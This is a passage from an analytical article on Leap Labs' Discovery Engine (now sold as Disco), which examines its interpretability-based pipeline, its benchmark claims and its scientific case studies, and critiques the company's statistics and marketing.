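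The reader also doubted that the approach worked. The launch announcement had called interpretability the "backbone" of knowledge discovery with deep learning, but the reader could think of hardly any cases where interpreting a network had revealed something useful about the subject it modeled. The reader mentioned that AI had found new ways to multiply matrices, but did not think this really counted as interpretability.

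Rumbelow replied that the first concern would be reasonable if Leap Labs were building advanced general-purpose systems, but that the company wanted to interpret narrow-domain ones. She gave three examples of discovery: her own study of immune cells, DeepMind's research with mathematicians, and a study of heart recordings. These examples show that the approach can work, but not how often.

She then asked whether the reader worried about risks from such narrow systems. The reader did not, but said methods developed for them might be a concern. They accepted that the plan was quite possibly useful, and said they had first mistaken the scientific aim for a direct attempt to reduce existential risk. They still disliked the word "backbone", but thought the two were now "on the same page".

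They had agreed that narrow scientific models were not a serious danger and that speeding up science was a separate aim from preventing an AI catastrophe. Leap Labs could easily concede this while science was a side project, but once science became its main business, the concession meant that most of the company's work no longer had a direct safety purpose. The reader's remaining worry about methods is also partly justified, because Leap Labs designs its methods to work on many kinds of model. PIZZA extended HiPe from image classifiers to GPT-4, although explaining a model's reply is very different from making the model more powerful.

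Rumbelow kept some ties to safety research after the change. She co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues with 28 others, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Her exact role is unclear because her initials are missing from the list of contributions. The review mainly covers ways to understand the internal workings of neural networks, but it also discusses "microscope AI", which means training a network on a dataset and then interpreting the network to learn about the data. It cites her immune-cell study as an example. According to the review, most scientists could not yet use this approach because few people have expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject together, but automation might change that.

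## The Discovery Engine and the evidence for it, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Leap Labs published the Discovery Engine, its attempt at that automation. A scientist supplies a table of measurements and chooses one column as the outcome. The system trains models to predict that outcome, then lists the patterns the models learned. Rumbelow, Patel and colleagues (2025) said in *The Discovery Engine* that the system was hundreds of times faster than manual analysis and needed only hundreds of samples.

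### How the system works

In their benchmark paper of June 2025, Foxabbott and colleagues describe four stages:

1. Clean the data. The system fills in missing values, removes duplicate rows and outliers, puts numerical columns on a common scale and turns categories into numbers.
2. Train many models, including neural networks and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), and keep the one that predicts best on data held back from training.
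3. Extract patterns from that model. A pattern is a set of conditions on some of the input columns that implies something notable about the outcome, such as a higher average.
4. Write a report that ranks the patterns and gives the statistical evidence for each.

The system labels a pattern a "discovery" if the existing data support it, and a "hypothesis" if the model predicts it by extrapolating beyond the data. A hypothesis needs new measurements before anyone should believe it. The term "discovery" is generous, since a pattern can qualify without being new, important or causal.

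Outsiders cannot check the third stage because Leap Labs keeps its extraction algorithms proprietary. *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization* (Faizi, Mehta and colleagues), a plant study with outside partners, lists some of what this stage uses: rankings of the most influential inputs, prototypes like those Tagade and Rumbelow made for images, and counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to an input that alter the model's output. The study does not explain how the system turns these into patterns.

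Foxabbott and colleagues write that the system uses language models only after it has tested the patterns, to summarise them and compare them with published research. The company wants its findings to come from the data alone, and a model trained on other material could introduce patterns from that material. Rumbelow also distrusts the material itself, arguing in her 2025 essay on AI in science that language models have learned from many published results that fail to replicate.

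Faizi and colleagues describe a slightly different order, in which language models help group and rank the patterns before the final check against the data. The check still protects against invented patterns, but the ranking could affect which real ones a scientist sees.

### The hepatitis C example

The benchmark paper illustrates a pattern with blood tests for hepatitis C. AST and ALP are enzymes that doctors measure to check the liver. Infection usually raises AST, so a high value is an expected warning sign. People with ALP between 50 and 66 units per litre have a lower risk than the sample as a whole. But among people whose AST is in the top fifth, the same ALP range is associated with a sharply higher risk.

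A model that gives each enzyme one fixed weight cannot represent this, because ALP would have to lower the prediction for some patients and raise it for others. Earlier research had linked hepatitis C only to ALP above 120, so Foxabbott and colleagues suggest the interaction may be new.

The reported test does not establish that, because it compares people who meet both conditions with the whole sample. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the sample had hepatitis C, compared with 40% of people with high AST and 45% of those who also had mid-range ALP. The test would compare 45% with 10% and give a very small p-value (the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance), yet nearly all of the difference would come from AST. A test of the interaction would compare people with high AST who also had mid-range ALP to those with high AST who did not, and the paper reports no such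 test.

### The benchmark on five published datasets

Foxabbott and colleagues ran the system on data from five published studies and compared its predictions with the studies' own. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, so 1 is a perfect score.

| Dataset | Measure | Original study | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
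| Concrete strength | Error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs, mean of 4 targets | R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone, mean of 15 targets | R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

The paper's claim to match or exceed earlier work in each case is true of these averages. The Discovery Engine scored higher on 19 of the 22 individual targets. It did slightly worse at predicting support for climate policy (0.44 against 0.46) and willingness to share climate information (0.73 against 0.74), and worse at predicting one ozone target, a count of high-ozone days (0.24 against 0.32).

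AUC, a secondary measure of how reliably a model ranks people with a condition above people without it, also fell, from 0.990 to 0.977 for hepatitis C and from 0.947 to 0.895 for hearing loss. The hearing-loss result is arguably a defeat, because AUC and precision both fell while accuracy rose by only 0.002, which would be about one person if the test set held a fifth of the study's 2,814 participants.

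The paper also describes one of the scores in the climate average inconsistently. Its table lists the score for sharing information as R², but its text describes the original study's 74% as classification accuracy, which can't meaningfully be averaged with R². Without that target, the Discovery Engine still has a small lead, with a mean of 0.40 against 0.38 for the original study.

Ozone is the most convincing result because the system beat the published scores on 14 of 15 targets, often by a lot. But those scores were baselines that the dataset's creators had intended as a starting point for others.

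Foxabbott and colleagues also say that their analysis took a few hours, while the original studies took weeks or months. But the original researchers also had to choose a question and prepare the data, which Leap Labs did not have to do. More importantly, the scores in the table measure only how well the automatic training of models works. Accurate predictions don't show that the extracted patterns are true or new. Measuring that would require data with known patterns planted in them, and the benchmark includes no such data.

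### The concrete result

The original concrete study had a root-mean-square error (roughly how far off a typical prediction was) of 3.26 megapascals. Foxabbott and colleagues report an error of 0.28 and describe the improvement as an order of magnitude, but they give no unit for that figure.

If the figure is in MPa, it is hard to believe. Test cylinders from a single batch of concrete usually differ in strength by more than that, and no model could predict those differences from the recipe.

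The system may instead have standardised the outcome, although this is an inference and is not stated in the paper. Standardising subtracts the mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation, so an error of 0.28 would equal 0.28 times the standard deviation of the strengths in the dataset. That is smaller than 3.26 MPa only if the standard deviation is below 3.26 ÷ 0.28, or about 11.6 MPa. If it were 15 MPa, for example, the true error would be 4.2 MPa and the Discovery Engine would have performed worse.

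In another company study, *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery*, Foxabbott, Mckee-Reid and colleagues (2025) say that the system standardised the numerical inputs. But the error they report for a numerical outcome, about 0.0014, makes sense only in the outcome's original units. The system evidently doesn't standardise every outcome, so the concrete figure remains unexplained.

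The split between training and test data also needs checking, because concrete datasets often contain near-identical mixes, and a model can score well by remembering them if some fall in each set. The cleaning stage needs checking too, because it removes duplicates and outliers, which could have made the test easier than the original one.

The original study ranked the age of the concrete as the most influential input, which is plausible because concrete keeps hardening for weeks after pouring. Age is not among the Discovery Engine's top three inputs. Foxabbott and colleagues attribute the difference to their model's better performance, but that argument fails if their model did not perform better.

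### Case studies with scientists

In its AI Conference profile, Leap Labs claimed two novel discoveries, in plant biology and meteorology, and linked to its own blog posts about them. Both projects also led to preprints in July 2025 with scientists from the partner institutions as co-authors. Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Rumbelow, makes a third claim, that the system found new markers that predict whether T-cell receptors, the proteins immune cells use to recognise targets, will react to tumours. There is no known paper or partner's statement about this finding.

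**Plant roots.** Faizi and colleagues, mainly from the Salk Institute in California and a plant research institute in Montpellier, studied how the small plant *Arabidopsis* lays out its roots. Linking every root tip to the stem by the straightest route moves water and nutrients efficiently but takes a lot of growth, while sharing branches saves growth but lengthens the route. The team scored each plant's balance between the two with a number called alpha, from 0 for the most efficient transport to 1 for the least growth.

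They averaged about 180,000 measurements from more than 10,000 plants into about 12,000 rows. They first ran the Discovery Engine on total root length, a well-studied trait, and it recovered known effects, such as the shorter roots of a particular double mutant. For alpha, it picked out the plant's age, the same double mutant and manganese. Plants that spent five days without manganese and then received plenty had especially low alpha, and more manganese generally meant lower alpha. The other nutrients had no comparable effect.

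Much of this confirmation came from the original dataset. In a new experiment, the team grew two mutants that lacked manganese transport proteins and were surprised to find that the mutants' alpha was no different from that of normal plants. Manganese in the growing medium seems to matter, but the mechanism is unknown.

Leap Labs' own account goes further than the preprint. The company described a combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures" and called it crucial for crops. The preprint reports the mutation and manganese as separate influences. The team grew a laboratory plant on agar plates and did not measure the yield of any crop.

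**Coastal winds.** Weather and climate models estimate the exchange of heat and momentum between air and sea with Monin–Obukhov similarity theory, which dates from the 1950s. In its simplest form, the theory gives the wind speed u at height z as

u(z) = (u\* / κ) × ln(z / z₀)

Here u\* reflects the wind's drag on the surface, κ is a constant of about 0.4 and z₀ describes the surface's roughness. The logarithm grows with z, so wind speed should always rise with height.

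The coastal study by Foxabbott and colleagues, two of them from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, used 81,036 observations from buoys with instruments about 3 and 5 metres above the sea. Wind speed fell with height in 19.8% of the observations. Within 3 kilometres of the coast, it did so in 26.8% of observations when the wind blew from the land and 16.8% when it blew from the sea. Beyond 12 kilometres, the difference reversed. Farther out, the system linked the fall in wind speed with height to weak winds over fast-moving waves, which can push the air from below.

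The 19.8% is a simple count, so it doesn't depend on the system's models. The best of the 103 models the system trained for this outcome had a perfect AUC of 1 on its training data but only 0.80 on test data, a sign that it had partly memorised the training examples. The significance tests give p-values as small as 10⁻¹³⁰, but these are too small because the tests treat readings taken ten minutes apart as independent, when conditions at sea often last for hours.

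The system had human help in finding these patterns. Before the analysis, the researchers built columns for whether the wind came from land, the distance to the coast and the speed of the waves relative to the wind. Earlier research had linked all three to failures of the theory. That makes it hard to accept the white paper's description of the method as free of bias and assumptions.

Leap Labs told investors and customers that it had found strong evidence "disproving a foundational assumption" of meteorology. The preprint is more modest, acknowledging that the theory was not meant for offshore conditions, that other researchers had already reported both anomalies it studies, and that confirming the coastal mechanism would require more observations. Its contribution is to measure how often, and under what conditions, the theory's assumptions fail at these sites.

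Independent research supports the general point. In *Characterizing Coastal Turbulence and Wind Speed Gradients Using an Anemometer Array*, Potter and E (2026) measured wind at four heights on a North Carolina beach tower and found that the theory's requirement of a constant layer near the surface failed about 60% of the time. But they measured from 14 to 26 metres up, left out winds blowing from the land, and found that average wind speed rose with height, so they did not test Leap Labs' main finding. They also do not cite it.

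### Criticism of the method

A reader commented on Rumbelow's 2025 essay that an interpretation may not describe its model accurately. The Discovery Engine partly addresses this by testing each pattern directly on the data, so a pattern can be true of the data even if the system's interpretation of the model was wrong.

That answer makes it less clear what interpretability contributes. Researchers have long had subgroup discovery methods, which search a table for combinations of conditions with unusual outcomes without first training a predictive model. The benchmark paper does not compare Leap Labs' approach with these methods, so it does not show whether the approach finds anything they miss.

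The reader may also doubt that the model describes the world accurately. This doubt is harder to answer because observational data rarely show what causes what. They also advised repeating an analysis with different models and subsets of the data, and checking that a model responds sensibly to extreme inputs. Experiments are better still, where possible. The plant team used mutants to test a causal idea, which failed.

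Another reader asked how the company decided whether a pattern was statistically significant. If a system tests 1,000 false patterns and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. The reader suggested shuffling the data and counting how many patterns still turned up, to estimate how many of those found in the original data were flukes. The benchmark paper mentions no correction for the number of patterns tested.

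PyPI's *Disco Python SDK*, the documentation for the company's current Python software, says that the p-values control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The company's product description in RNWY's *Disco*, a directory entry, adds that the system validates each pattern on data held back from the search. Holding data back is the more important safeguard, because thresholds chosen to fit one set of data will almost always fit that data well. These changes answer the objection in principle, but they don't correct the 2025 results.

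In the white paper, Leap Labs said that its Montpellier partners would typically have spent months scrolling through spreadsheets to find what the system found in under an hour. This surprised a reader who worked in ecology, where statistical software was common ten years earlier and machine learning was already gaining ground. A skilled analyst would be a fairer comparison for the system's speed than someone scrolling through spreadsheets.

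### Language models and scientific data

In her 2025 essay, Rumbelow recommended using language models for what they do well, such as writing text and routine code, and data-driven methods for nearly everything else. She worried that automated "AI scientists" would flood the literature with convincing papers containing subtle errors. According to Summify, she also said that language models alone tend to hallucinate and overgeneralise when given raw scientific data, but become much more capable with a tool like the Discovery Engine.

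Her objection applies less to agents that write and run their own analysis code, since the model does not have to read the numbers itself. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, which proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes a program to test it, runs the program and uses the result to choose the next hypothesis.

The system looks for results that change the language model's answers about whether a hypothesis is true. It prompts the model several times before and after providing the test result. Suppose the model answers "true" in two of ten tries beforehand and in all ten afterwards. The method adds one notional "true" and one notional "false" to the count, so the estimated belief starts at 3/12, or 25%. Pooling all the answers raises it to 13/22, or 59%. Because the estimate has crossed 50%, the result counts as a surprise, and the system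 explores related hypotheses.

This method tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets and found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. About two-thirds of these also surprised human experts. A surprising result can still be false, however, and testing 500 hypotheses on one dataset brings the same risk of flukes that Leap Labs faces. The method also starts from what a language model has already learned, so it depends on published knowledge in the way Rumbelow wanted to avoid.

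Still, Agarwal and colleagues got these results with GPT-4o, which was far behind the leading models by late 2026. Leap Labs says in its product description that nobody can replicate its system by "asking an LLM to look at a CSV", a simple data file. That may be true, but a more serious competitor is a current agent with statistical software and hours to work, and no published test compares one with Leap Labs' system.

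### The current product

Leap Labs now sells the system as Disco. Scientists can run it from Python, and AI agents can call it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. This fits Rumbelow's view that the two work best together.

According to PyPI, Disco accepts tables of up to 5 gigabytes and usually takes a few minutes. A run is free if the user lets the company publish the results, while private runs cost credits. In the documentation's example, a 10.5-megabyte table with 25 columns costs $5.50. Disco does not accept images, which were the only data the company's first library could handle.

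According to the documentation, users should exclude any column that restates the outcome in another form, since the system would otherwise report a trivial pattern, so they still have to know their data. Language models are now optional in private runs. Turning them on improves the data cleaning and the final report, so they can now affect a run before the system has found any patterns. With them off, Disco does not check for novelty and marks every pattern as confirming existing knowledge.

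The service appears to have been running in late 2026. MCPBundles, a directory of tools for AI agents, last checked Disco on 21 November. The directory lists credits at $1 each, ten times the price in the Python documentation, so one of the two prices is probably out of date.

There is little sign of wide use. Glama's *Disco*, another directory listing, shows six stars for the product's public code repository, though stars are a poor measure of paying customers. The company reported 11 scientific collaborations in its AI Conference profile but does not appear to have named a paying customer for the Discovery Engine.
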